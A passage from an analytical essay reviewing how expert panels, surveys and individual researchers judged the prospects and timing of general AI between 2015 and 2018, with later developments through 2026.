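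Walsh found better evidence that the public expected general AI sooner than researchers did. He invited readers of an online article to take his survey, and 548 responded. Their median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2039, more than twenty years earlier than the dates given by the AI and robotics researchers. On average, they thought 37 of the 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades, compared with 31 for the AI researchers and 29 for the roboticists. But the article was about a program that had just beaten leading poker players, and it mentioned a well-known estimate of how many jobs machines could take over. People who had just read it and chose to respond may have expected more from AI than the public at large.

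## What expert panels told governments and the public

Members of an expert panel have to agree on one text, unlike people answering a survey. They can correct each other and explain their views, but readers cannot see how many of them held a view, or how firmly. Four panel reports touched on general AI between September 2016 and January 2017. They came from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, the National Science and Technology Council, JASON, and the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016).

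| Report | Who wrote it | Who asked for it | What it drew on | When general AI might come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Hundred Year Study, September 2016 | 17 researchers and scholars | The study's own Standing Committee | The members' expertise | No date |
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Government officials | The White House | Five workshops, 161 written comments | Not for at least decades |
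| House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, October 2016 | Members of Parliament | The committee itself | 67 submissions, 12 witnesses, a visit to DeepMind | Experts disagree |
| JASON, January 2017 | Scientific advisers, unnamed | The Defense Department | 17 speakers over three days | No date, and no sign of a breakthrough |

### The Stanford panel

A seven-member Standing Committee chose the subject of the first One Hundred Year Study report and recruited Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, to lead the panel. The committee asked how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030, in areas such as transport, healthcare and education. It did not ask when general AI would arrive, and the panel gave no date.

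As evidence that no "general purpose" AI existed, the panel pointed out that each application took years of work and had to start largely from scratch. Several members knew this first-hand. Rodney Brooks ran a robotics company, and others worked at Microsoft and at X, formerly Google X.

But in computer vision, some of the work was already reusable. JASON describes how engineers with few labelled pictures had come to follow a standard procedure. They took a network trained on ImageNet, froze the layers that detect visual features, and retrained only the last few layers on the new pictures. This worked because roughly the same features are useful for many kinds of image. The panel was right that no system was general, since each new use still needed its own examples and engineers, but it was less accurate to describe each application as a "unique construction".

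The panel also held that a pocket calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind. If so, machines could become more general by degrees, and the lack of a fully general machine is weak evidence of how far they have progressed. The panel did not suggest a way to measure that progress.

The panel was bolder in its overview, where it wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". It also thought machines with lasting goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. It gave no argument alongside either claim. Both were replies to films and newspapers, which may explain why the panel treated them as obvious.

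### The White House report

Leading researchers told the officials behind the National Science and Technology Council's report that they expected rapid progress to continue but saw "no clear path toward General AI". The officials sat on a subcommittee formed in May 2016, with members from agencies including the Treasury and the CIA. More than 2,000 people attended its workshops.

The Council cited both the failure of earlier attempts to broaden narrow systems and a history of excessive optimism. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. Such errors are a reason to distrust early dates, but they cannot be used to work out a better one. In another note, the Council cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead "rarely better than coin-flips". That finding would also apply to the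 Council's own statement that broadly applicable machine intelligence was very unlikely within 20 years.

The Council relied on "the current consensus of the private-sector expert community" for its view that general AI was at least decades away. It did not say who belonged to this community or how it had established the consensus. The Council probably used "private-sector" to mean anyone outside the federal government, since it also applied the term to its workshop partners, which were universities and professional associations.

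The date of general AI mattered little to the Council's advice, because the Council thought the right policies for the near and medium term were almost the same whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. President Obama was similarly relaxed about the date in an interview that MIRI quotes. He spoke of "three decades, five decades, whatever the latest estimates are", and added that general AI might never come.

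### The JASON study

Of the four groups, only JASON had a sponsor that asked directly about general intelligence. The Defense Department wanted robots that could cope with unfamiliar and uncertain surroundings, believed that this required AGI, and asked whether the necessary breakthroughs had happened. JASON answered "Generally speaking, no", because progress was still coming one domain at a time. It accepted that deep learning worked in some open settings, such as city driving, but denied that this involved any elements of general intelligence. It advised the department to keep its spending on AGI modest.

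JASON's best argument came from the history of games. People had treated both chess and Go as tests of general intelligence, and specialised programs had passed both. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, the *New York Times* reported that Go was different and expected that a machine able to beat a human Go champion would be a sign of AI becoming as good as real intelligence. AlphaGo did so in 2016, but JASON saw no advance in general machine cognition.

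This was a good reason not to infer general AI from a victory at Go, but it did not show that general AI needed a different kind of method. JASON's discussion of computer vision suggested that it might not. The report includes a picture of a street scene with an accordion player. Programs of the time could outline the people, estimate their poses and recognise the accordion, but they could not discuss whether a passer-by was about to put money in the player's tip bag. JASON found no clear line between what programs could do and what seemed to need general intelligence. It thought that deep learning might one day handle the tip-bag question too, given data on enough human activities. Models trained on both text and images have since learned to discuss scenes like this.

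That concession is hard to reconcile with JASON's view that deep learning might affect AGI "only modestly". The reason may be that JASON treated AGI as a small research area within AI, where it saw no revolution. That was a fair description of the area, but researchers elsewhere in AI could also produce general abilities, and the state of this small area was weak evidence about whether they would.

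JASON listed areas of AI that it did not expect to leap forward soon, including systems modelled on biological minds. It called the list a "collective (if subjective) judgment" and said every item was open to lively argument. It also pointed out that neural networks had themselves long been a backwater.

### The House of Commons committee

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began its inquiry in March 2016, after the British government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee's members were politicians who relied on what others told them. They described existing AI as "narrow and specific" and quoted the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, who spoke of "specialised tricks". DeepMind had told them that AlphaGo could, for the moment, only play Go.

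As one example of what was missing, the MPs wrote that translation programs had improved but did not understand what a text meant or implied. They said such understanding would take general AI but gave no argument for this, although Boden's lecture was one of their sources on the programs' weaknesses.

The MPs reported continuing debate about when general AI might come and whether it was possible at all. They also quoted a warning by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two physicists that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever". Tania Mathias, the interim chair, told the press that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars*, according to Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

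### How independent the panels were

Agreement among the panels would be stronger evidence if each had reached its view separately. JASON supported its verdict on AGI with a quotation from the Stanford panel's report, which it called a consensus effort by prominent researchers. The quoted passage is about machines with lasting goals and threats to humanity but doesn't address whether one system could learn many kinds of task, so it supports only part of what JASON meant by AGI. JASON had heard its speakers in June and July, before the Stanford report came out, so it may have formed its view before adding the quotation.

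The National Science and Technology Council also cited the Stanford report, though only for the history of AI and as an example of regular monitoring. The two groups were more closely connected through people such as Greg Hager, a member of the Stanford panel and a past chair of the Computing Community Consortium, which co-hosted one of the White House workshops. Stanford University co-hosted another. Wright and Hager's *White House OSTP Report* (2016) later announced the government's report on the consortium's blog.

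JASON did not say who wrote its study, so readers cannot tell from it whether William Press, a Stanford panellist and long-standing JASON member, took part. None of the 17 people who briefed JASON sat on the Stanford panel.

AAAI, the society whose fellows Etzioni had polled, had links to all four reports. Its members mostly worked in mainstream AI research.

- The Stanford study took as its model a review that Eric Horvitz had organised in 2008 and 2009 as AAAI's president. Horvitz and three others on the seven-member Standing Committee were past presidents of AAAI, and Etzioni himself sat on the panel.
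- AAAI co-hosted a White House workshop and sent written comments.
- Its president, Tom Dietterich, briefed JASON.
- Stephen Muggleton represented it before the British MPs on 24 May 2016, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016).

Because the four reports drew on one professional community, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate groups would be. If mainstream researchers were overlooking something, it was likely to be missing from all four reports. These links do not show that AAAI dictated anyone's conclusions, and a panel on AI could hardly have avoided the field's main scientific society.

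At least six of JASON's outside speakers gave talks on general or human-level AI, including Russell, who spoke on "Prospects for General Intelligence". JASON mentions none of them in its passage on AGI. It writes there that most computer scientists found claims of an existential threat "at best uninformed", a view Russell did not share.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price each sent comments to both the White House and the MPs. The MPs reported a debate, while the White House reported a consensus. Since the two had heard from some of the same people, part of the difference probably came from how each saw its job. A parliamentary committee can simply record that witnesses disagree, but a government body is expected to give an assessment.

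### The panels' confidence and the range of opinion

The White House report shows more expert disagreement in its notes than in its main text. The note to the "consensus" sentence gives a range of expert opinion on when general AI would arrive, from 2030 to centuries away. In 2016, some experts therefore expected general AI within 14 years, well before the supposed consensus allowed.

The National Science and Technology Council, which thought general AI very unlikely within 20 years, also cited Müller and Bostrom's survey. A straight line between the survey's median dates for a 10 and a 50 percent chance of HLMI gives about a 41 percent chance by 2036, the end of the Council's 20 years. The difference comes partly from the survey's unusual sample and partly from definitions, because the Council described the answers as being about "human-level General AI", which is more demanding than the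 survey's HLMI. The 2016 researcher survey, still unpublished at the time, supports the Council's view more, because one version of its question produced a much lower chance over the same 20 years.

MIRI's post includes some of the 161 written comments. AAAI wrote that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence as Bostrom described it. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, another professional society, thought that broad superhuman intelligence was decades away and might never come. At the other extreme, GoodAI, a company trying to build AGI, described how it planned to train its system, and a respondent from Boeing believed that a laboratory in Iceland already had a first prototype. MIRI chose the comments for what they said about safety and the long term, so they don't show how common each view was. But they suggest that the Council's "consensus" was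 close to the professional societies' position and left out people who disagreed.

"At least decades" was a reasonable summary of what most researchers expected, but it gave a poor sense of how sure they were, so a reader in government could easily have mistaken a majority opinion for an established finding.

### The second Stanford panel

The One Hundred Year Study appoints a new panel every five years. The second panel, led by the computer scientist Michael Littman, published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in September 2021. Unlike the first panel, it directly addressed the prospects for more general AI.

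It still classed the leading applications as narrow and described the field as far from fully general systems. But it reported important progress on three abilities: learning without labelled examples, learning to solve problems in several domains without extensive retraining for each, and generalising from one task to another.

The 2016 panel had based its finding on the years of separate work that each application required. After GPT-3, not every application required such work, but the second panel still judged general AI to be far off. Its members included Julie Shah, a roboticist who had served on the first panel; Terah Lyons, who had been executive secretary of the White House subcommittee; Walsh, who had run the 2017 survey; and Melanie Mitchell, one of the researchers Hanson had questioned.

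## Arguments that general AI was still far off

The expert panels mostly gave verdicts on general AI without much reasoning. Individual researchers explained their doubts in more detail in papers, talks and essays from 2015 to early 2018. Most argued that existing methods lacked something important, but said much less about how hard it would be to find. Several gave no date for when general AI might arrive.

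### Missing ingredients

Lake and colleagues turned to research on infants and children to work out what the networks of 2016 lacked. They listed five abilities that help people to learn quickly:

- Intuitive physics, or a basic grasp of how objects behave. By the age of two months, infants expect objects to keep existing, to stay in one piece and not to pass through each other.
- Intuitive psychology, which includes knowing that other people have goals. Someone who watches an expert at Frostbite avoid the birds can infer that birds are dangerous without ever touching one.
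- Compositionality, which means building new ideas out of familiar parts. A person can describe an unfamiliar vehicle as two wheels joined by a platform, with a post and handlebars on top.
- Causal models, or knowledge of what brings things about. A captioning network of the time often named the right objects in a photograph but missed the forces acting on them or what the people had in mind.
- Learning to learn, which means using experience of earlier tasks to learn new ones faster.

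The argument was that people learn new tasks quickly because they already have these abilities, and the networks had few of them. Building machines that learn like people would therefore require going beyond the engineering trends of the time.

PhysNet, a Facebook neural network, predicted from pictures whether a stack of blocks would fall. It matched people on photographs of real towers and beat them on computer-generated images. But it needed 100,000 to 200,000 training scenes to answer this one question about towers of two to four blocks. People can also predict what would happen if someone bumped the table, glued two blocks together or made some of them out of lead. Lake and colleagues favoured the idea that people run a rough mental simulation, like the physics software in a video game, and can use it to answer any question about the scene.

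They made a similar case about psychology. If A walks towards a box and B steps in the way, B seems to be hindering A. But if the box contains something harmful and A doesn't know, B is helping, and if A knows and wants it anyway, B is being paternalistic. A network that relied on visual cues would need another exception for every version, whereas a system that tracked what A wants and believes could handle them all.

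Lake and colleagues left open the possibility that neural networks could acquire these abilities. They took no position on whether people are born with them or learn them, and they were unsure whether a system like PhysNet could become as flexible as a person.

Nineteen DeepMind researchers, including co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, replied in the same journal with *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues, 2017). They accepted the list of abilities but wanted machines to learn them with as little hand-design as possible. Researchers could write down a model of physics because it is a mature science, but nobody knew how to write an equally detailed model of human conversation, Japanese cuisine or ice skating.

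The two sides also disagreed about what counted as a head start. A DeepMind network could draw plausible new versions of an unfamiliar character after seeing it once, and the same network also worked on faces. Lake and colleagues had objected that it needed extensive training beforehand. Botvinick and colleagues replied that their critics' own program, which had the idea of pen strokes built in, depended on the "pretraining" of its designer. This was a fair point, although the network's drawings sometimes strayed too far from the original character. Botvinick and colleagues conceded that learning more from limited data remained a key challenge.

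The disagreement affected how far off general AI seemed, because it would take engineers an enormous amount of work to supply detailed knowledge of every subject, whereas progress might be much faster if one learning method could acquire it all from experience. Later results have mostly favoured DeepMind's side. In 2023 Lake himself, with Marco Baroni, reported that a fairly standard network could combine newly learned words about as systematically as people do, after training on many small tasks of that kind. In 2025 Garrido and colleagues at Meta found that a network trained only to predict hidden parts of videos had learned to tell some physically impossible scenes from possible ones.

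### Dependence on labelled data

Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, thought researchers first had to work out how machines could learn by observation before they could reach human-level AI. People and animals learn most of what they know by watching the world, without anyone naming what they see. The successful systems of 2016 had learned from labels or rewards, and nobody knew how to make a machine learn nearly as much from observation. In talks that year, LeCun compared intelligence to a cake. Unsupervised learning, which uses neither labels nor rewards, was the cake itself, learning from labels was the icing, and reinforcement learning was the cherry on top.

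Some arithmetic shows why labels seemed such a poor diet. An ImageNet label picks out one of 1,000 categories, so it carries at most

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits

of information. The 1.28 million labels in the training set therefore carry about 13 million bits between them. The network that won the 2012 contest had 60 million adjustable parameters. By contrast, a single uncompressed colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains

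256 × 256 × 24 ≈ 1.6 million bits

so eight such pictures contain roughly as many bits as all the labels together. Many of those bits are redundant, since neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, but a learner that could use even a small fraction of them would have far more to learn from.

LeCun hoped to train networks on video, which nobody would have to label. As the psychologist Gary Marcus explains in his critique *Deep Learning* (2018), a network tries to predict the next frame, and the frame that actually follows serves as the correct answer. One difficulty was that several different frames could follow, and a network that had to predict every pixel tended to average them into a blur.

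Andrew Ng, then head of AI research at Baidu, described the limits of labelled data in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Now* (2016), an article in *Harvard Business Review*. He wrote that systems learned to turn an input into an output from many examples of both. A program that tags people in photographs needed tens to hundreds of thousands of pictures, and a speech recogniser needed tens of thousands of hours of audio. Ng's rule of thumb was that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it, either now or soon. He repeated the rule to *Fortune* in January 2017.

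| Task | Time a person needs | Machines in 2016 | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a photograph has people in it | Under a second | Good, given enough labelled pictures | Yes |
| Choose a move in a professional Go game | Often minutes | Better than the best players | It makes no prediction |
| Say whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or the pin | Under a second | No dependable method | No |

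Go shows that AI could do more than Ng's rule covered. AlphaGo's policy network made the kind of quick judgement Ng had in mind, and a search combined many such judgements into a much longer calculation. The carrot question, from Marcus's work on common sense, breaks the rule. People can answer it as quickly as they can spot a person in a photograph, but it belongs to an endless variety of questions about everyday things, and nobody could collect labelled examples of them all. Whether AI could do a task therefore depended less on how quickly people could do it than on whether someone could collect examples that covered the range of cases. Marcus objected that Ng was promising too much, since people also understand sentences in under a second and machines could not do so reliably.

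Ng had qualified his claim with "probably" and "near future", and within a few years language models were answering such questions, though they did not learn to do so mainly from the labelled pairs he had described.

The best reply to LeCun at the time was that unsupervised learning was already making progress. Botvinick and colleagues cited networks that learned rich structure from images and video and made fewer of the silly mistakes that Lake and colleagues had pointed out. Marcus, however, thought that a network trained on video would still need huge amounts of data and would be no better at open-ended reasoning.

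Language models largely removed the obstacle by training on text instead of video. They learn to predict the next word, and the text already contains the correct answer. Developers still use human examples and rewards later in training, like the icing on LeCun's cake.

LeCun has not concluded that general AI is close. He left Meta, Facebook's parent company, around the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which builds "world models" that learn to predict what will happen in a physical scene. In 2025 and 2026 he continued to argue that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, because text leaves out most of what people learn by seeing and acting. The 2025 video experiment, from a paper he co-authored, gives this view some support, because the video network spotted impossible scenes better than models that reasoned mainly in text. But success at one kind of physical judgement does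 not show that world models are the way to general AI, or that language models cannot learn this kind of judgement with other training.

### Common sense

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis asked the carrot question in a 2015 review of common-sense reasoning. They also asked whether Prince William is taller than his baby son and whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. People can answer such questions without being trained on them, by combining what they know about babies, salads or shirts. As far as Marcus knew in early 2018, nobody had tried to answer them with deep learning.

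In his critique he used them as part of a broader argument:

1. Deep learning learns to turn inputs into outputs from examples, and it works well only when new cases resemble those examples.
2. Language and everyday life constantly produce cases that don't resemble earlier ones.
3. General AI will therefore need other methods alongside deep learning.

Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning, including its need for data, its opacity and its difficulty in telling causes from correlations. He traced many of them to the first premise, which he had tested in 1997 by training small networks on a very simple task, copying binary numbers. He used only even numbers in training. The networks then copied other even numbers correctly but failed on every odd one. Given 15, a typical network answered 14.

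The training rule explains the error. In binary, 15 is 1111 and 14 is 1110. The last digit of every even number is 0. Training changes the strength w of a connection in proportion to the input x that it carries:

change in w = −η · δ · x

where δ is the error signal at the other end. If x is always 0, the connection never changes, so the network learns nothing about what to do with a 1 in the last place. Meanwhile, the output for that place learns to stay at 0, because 0 was always correct.

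A person would normally guess that the rule is "copy the number". But the even numbers in the training examples fit "copy the number and set the last digit to 0" equally well, and the network lacked the human preference for the first rule. A designer could supply that preference by making the network treat every digit the same way. Image networks have a similar assumption built in, which lets them recognise an object that has moved to another part of the picture. Marcus accepted this but pointed out that it solves only one kind of problem. His experiment is good evidence that a network needs either suitable built-in assumptions or broader training, but it does not show that deep learning cannot provide them.

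Marcus proposed combining deep learning with symbolic AI, in which programmers represent knowledge as explicit rules with variables. For example, the equation f = ma works for any mass and acceleration, including values nobody has tried before. Symbolic systems had often been brittle, but Marcus noted that researchers had mostly developed them with far less data and computing power.

Nine of the ten headings in Marcus's list include the sensible qualification "thus far", but his conclusion went further. The lack of a solution within deep learning in 2018 was a reason to look elsewhere, but only modest evidence that no such solution existed. His claim that the problem had lasted twenty years is a stronger argument, though for most of that time few people had trained large networks.

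Tom Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, replied on Twitter that Marcus had undervalued what deep learning had already done. Translation networks converted a sentence into an internal representation and generated a new sentence from it, and they worked better than anything symbolic AI had produced. This was a good answer to the idea that deep learning could only sort inputs into categories, but it did not address common sense, because a program can often translate a sentence about a carrot without knowing what a pin would do to it.

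Later language models overcame much of the problem through broader training. Marcus had thought that a wider range of examples would help more with images than with language. He had also written that deep learning had no way to learn a concept from a verbal definition, as people do when told that a "schmister" is a sister aged between 10 and 21. In 2020 GPT-3 could use an invented word in a sensible sentence after reading its definition. It still made strange mistakes. When Davis and Marcus gave it a story that year about someone who drinks cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it, the model wrote that the person then died. More recent models handle such stories well, but they can still fail on problems that differ enough from their training data.

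Marcus now says that the industry has quietly adopted his proposal. In an interview that appeared on 7 November, reported in Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), he claims that since late 2023 AI companies have surrounded their language models with conventional programming while letting the public believe that progress comes from bigger models. He counts these combinations as neurosymbolic AI, the mixture of networks and rules that he has long recommended.

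There is some evidence for this. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the more than 500,000 lines of code behind Claude Code, its programming assistant. According to Infobae, a university study estimated that 98.4 percent of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model specifies an action and the program carries it out. The columnist, who builds such systems for companies, says that until 2025 a model running ten steps in a row would lose track of its task.

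But the percentage shows little about where the intelligence comes from, because counting lines of code leaves out the model itself. In 2018 Marcus wanted symbolic systems to take over inference and abstraction, which he thought deep learning did badly. The code around a model like Claude mostly manages its permissions, tools and memory, while the model does most of the reasoning. Marcus was right that useful systems would combine networks with ordinary programs, but the networks do much more of the work than he expected.

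### Mistaking performance for competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a member of the first Stanford panel, was more concerned with how people interpret a machine's success. He argued in a short piece, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), that a machine's performance on one task is a poor guide to what else it can do, and he developed the argument in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). When a person does one thing well, we assume that he or she can do related things too, and we are usually right because human abilities tend to come together. A machine may do one task well without being able to do related ones.

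His example was a photograph of people playing frisbee in a park. Someone who describes the picture correctly can presumably also say what shape a frisbee is, whether a person can eat one and whether a three-month-old baby could play. An image-labelling program from 2017 might produce the same description but be unable to answer any of these questions.

Brooks also thought that people who expected a leap from specialised programs to general AI should explain how it would happen. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) said more bluntly that anyone who predicts the leap without an explanation is "just making stuff up". This demand for evidence was reasonable, but it applies to predictions that general AI will arrive late as well as to predictions that it will arrive early.

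Brooks also did not think that people always expect too much of technology. The essay starts from Amara's law, the forecaster Roy Amara's claim that we overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Brooks confirmed this in a 2018 Econlib interview, *Rodney Brooks on Artificial Intelligence*. The law is hard to use for forecasting, since it does not specify when the short run ends.

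The DeepMind researchers' commentary was a response to Lake and colleagues, but it can also be used to answer Brooks. The researchers pointed out that learning systems had succeeded at object recognition, speech recognition, speech generation, translation and games, all tasks that hand-written programs had long failed to do well. Each system had only one of these skills, so Brooks's warning applied to each. But success on such different tasks was evidence that the learning method could be used widely, and the method was what mattered for future systems.

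Current models that handle both images and text can describe the frisbee players and answer the questions. But their skills are still more uneven than a person's, as their results on unfamiliar puzzle games show, so an impressive performance can mislead.

Brooks remains sceptical about quick change. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as denying that coding is about to disappear as a job, or that AI programs are about to replace scientists, machines to replace human drivers everywhere, or humanoid robots to replace people in physical jobs. All four denials are about whole occupations, so they could still be true if AI took over much of the writing of software, as coding assistants have begun to do. Brooks also thinks that overexcited predictions are as old as the field, and that the only difference now is that they have reached the wider public.

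Brooks has been unusually willing to let others check his forecasts. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has reviewed every year since. One was that a robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog would not appear before 2048. *Rodney Brooks' Technology Predictions Scorecard*, a summary by calvinfo, describes his eight-year review, in which he discussed what he had got right and wrong and added new predictions.

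### The record of failed forecasts

The last argument is based on the record of past predictions rather than on how AI systems work. Researchers had been predicting general AI since the 1950s, and the early dates had passed without it. Newer forecasts resembled the old ones, so they were probably too early as well. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala provided the main evidence by analyzing 95 dated predictions. More than a third placed general AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

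Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for Open Philanthropy, checked the original sources and found that later writers had commonly exaggerated the early hype. One often-quoted forecast comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine, which reported that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could travel around the Moon for months, although the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

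In another familiar example, Herbert Simon said in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like HLMI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are able to do every job, so this remark does not make Simon's claim about what machines could do much more modest.

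Some of the optimism was real. Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin to design ever better machines around 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent" machine to 1994, give or take ten years.

Muehlhauser's more important finding is that this kind of optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973 and did not keep coming back. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly in commercial expert systems, and few people then expected general AI soon. Researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against inflated hopes. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI made from 1971 to 1992.

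The same collection, assembled by contractors working with MIRI, is also a poor sample of expert opinion. Of its 65 individual forecasts, 46 came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. Most researchers published no forecast, and the skeptical ones probably had less reason to publish one.

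A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of what the wider field believed. Of these, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50. The first group was wrong by 1992. Whether the second was wrong by 2022 depends on how one defines human-level intelligence.

Judging forecasts by such a record also has a logical problem. Until an invention happens, every forecast whose date has passed will have been too early, and no forecast can be shown to be too late. The record will therefore contain only early errors, whether the invention is one year away or a hundred.

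Critics who examined the methods had a better record. Muehlhauser judged that Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on the AI programs of his day was largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) notes the resemblance between Dreyfus's survey and Marcus's list of limits. Dreyfus was right, however, because the symbolic methods he criticised did not scale up as their inventors hoped. Deep learning did scale up, and language models based on it overcame several of the weaknesses Marcus listed.

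Later forecasts do not show a consistent bias towards optimism. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus found only weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, found that language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts. Anyone who had moved the experts' predicted dates later to correct for past optimism would have been even more surprised.

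## Arguments that general AI could arrive soon

Most people who took early arrival seriously around 2016 argued that nobody could safely rule out general AI, or something with comparable effects, within about 20 years. This is a weaker claim than a forecast and needs less evidence. A few writers went further. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) argued that superhuman AI was reasonably possible within five to ten years, while admitting that the future of science is very hard to predict.

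### Karnofsky's estimate

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more. Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority, and he wrote that he would have ranked them lower without this estimate.

Karnofsky also described how far his estimate might move with more research. He was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would arrive at 10 percent or more, and highly confident that it would arrive at 1 percent or more. Someone who has just picked up a strange coin and someone who has tossed it a thousand times may both give heads a 50 percent chance, but only the second can be sure that more tosses won't change the estimate. Karnofsky thought it would take at least six to twelve months of work, or some new information, to bring his figure below 10 percent.

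He gave surveys little weight, partly because he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff. He also worried that enthusiasts might be over-represented, and that respondents were assuming research would continue at its past pace without allowing for the influx of money and people into the field, which would make their dates too late. And if a few approaches turned out to be very general, a survey would give the people working on them no more weight than anyone else.

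Karnofsky relied more on long discussions with three machine learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were early in their careers and close friends of his. (Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic.) With three others, they drafted a list of "core open problems", meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do and researchers had not managed to reproduce. Karnofsky took several things from this work:

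- The list was not clearly very long, and one solution might deal with several problems.
- Further development of deep learning might solve many of them.
- None clearly required decades of trial and error or a better understanding of the brain.
- Taken together, the participants' own guesses pointed to a chance of at least 10 percent within 20 years.

He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, for which he could name several difficult steps, some involving slow experiments and regulatory approval. He gave this meat at most a 5 percent chance of competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

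The obvious weakness is that outsiders could not check the main evidence, a private list of obstacles written by six researchers who worked on related methods. The list could also be incomplete, since people can only list the obstacles they know about. Karnofsky conceded both points and did not expect to convince readers who lacked his contacts. He also wrote that there was no solid justification for assigning a probability below 10 percent. That may be true, but he had said in the same post that there was no solid basis for any estimate, so it is hard to see why only people with lower estimates should have to justify them.

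Karnofsky relied on his colleague Muehlhauser's study for the history of failed forecasts. He discounted researchers' views a little, because people tend to be enthusiastic about their own field, but he saw no reason in the history to discount them much more. He also admitted that he might well have believed the early optimists, which means that his method of talking at length to talented researchers could have misled him in the 1960s.

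Another objection is that a change as large as the industrial revolution should need extraordinary evidence. Karnofsky answered that there had been two such changes in the last 10,000 years, one of them in the last 300. The choice of period matters a great deal. Two transitions in 10,000 years give

20 × 2 / 10,000 = 0.4 percent

for an average 20-year period, and one in 300 years gives almost 7 percent. Karnofsky did not do this calculation, but he did argue that each transition had sped up innovation and so made another more likely. Anyone who accepts that will think the second figure more relevant, and then 10 percent is not a remarkable claim.

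### How little was known about timelines

In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a review of the evidence for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2015) answered the title's question with "Very little." He first defined HLMI more precisely, as a machine that could match the median worker in 95 percent of the occupations on the official American list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. This cost limit makes his HLMI much easier to reach than the version in the 2016 researcher survey, which had to be cheaper than people.

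Karnofsky thought the best survey evidence came from the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll, because the pollsters had chosen that group by an objective criterion. The group's median date for a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky noted that both dates fell within the 20 years he was considering.

Muehlhauser suggested that such dates may come from people who have no idea when a technology will arrive. They may tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner requires a visible path and anything later sounds overconfident. Judging by eye from a chart of past forecasts, he thought the median forecast had moved about one year later with each calendar year, which would mean the forecasts contained little information about the technology.

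Muehlhauser also described a rougher method: list what current systems lack and guess the shortest time it could take to develop it. For instance, the most general program of 2015 could not yet beat all the old Atari games, so one might allow at least 15 years before a program could match people on every PlayStation 3 game. He had seen nobody base such guesses on much more than intuition, but the method was part of why he was confident that HLMI would not arrive within ten years.

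His own 70 percent interval ran from 10 to 120 years, and he said that on another day he might have answered 15 to 90. Such an interval is too wide to be much of a test of Karnofsky's estimate. If the 70 percent is spread evenly over the 110 years, about 6 percent falls between 10 and 20 years from the date of writing. If more of it falls in the early years, that figure could be several times higher.

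Muehlhauser sometimes changed another forecaster's mind about part of an argument, such as how much past failures should count, but the person's predicted date for general AI stayed almost the same. He suspected that people's predictions, perhaps including his own, did not come from the reasons they gave.

### A few general methods or many special ones

Karnofsky distinguished what people do, such as studying physics or writing a memo, from the algorithms that make it possible. Many of the people he talked to assumed that each activity needed its own algorithm, so AI would advance through very many separate inventions. Others thought the brain reuses a small set of algorithms, and that a few broad methods might lead to rapid progress on almost everything. He believed neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either view.

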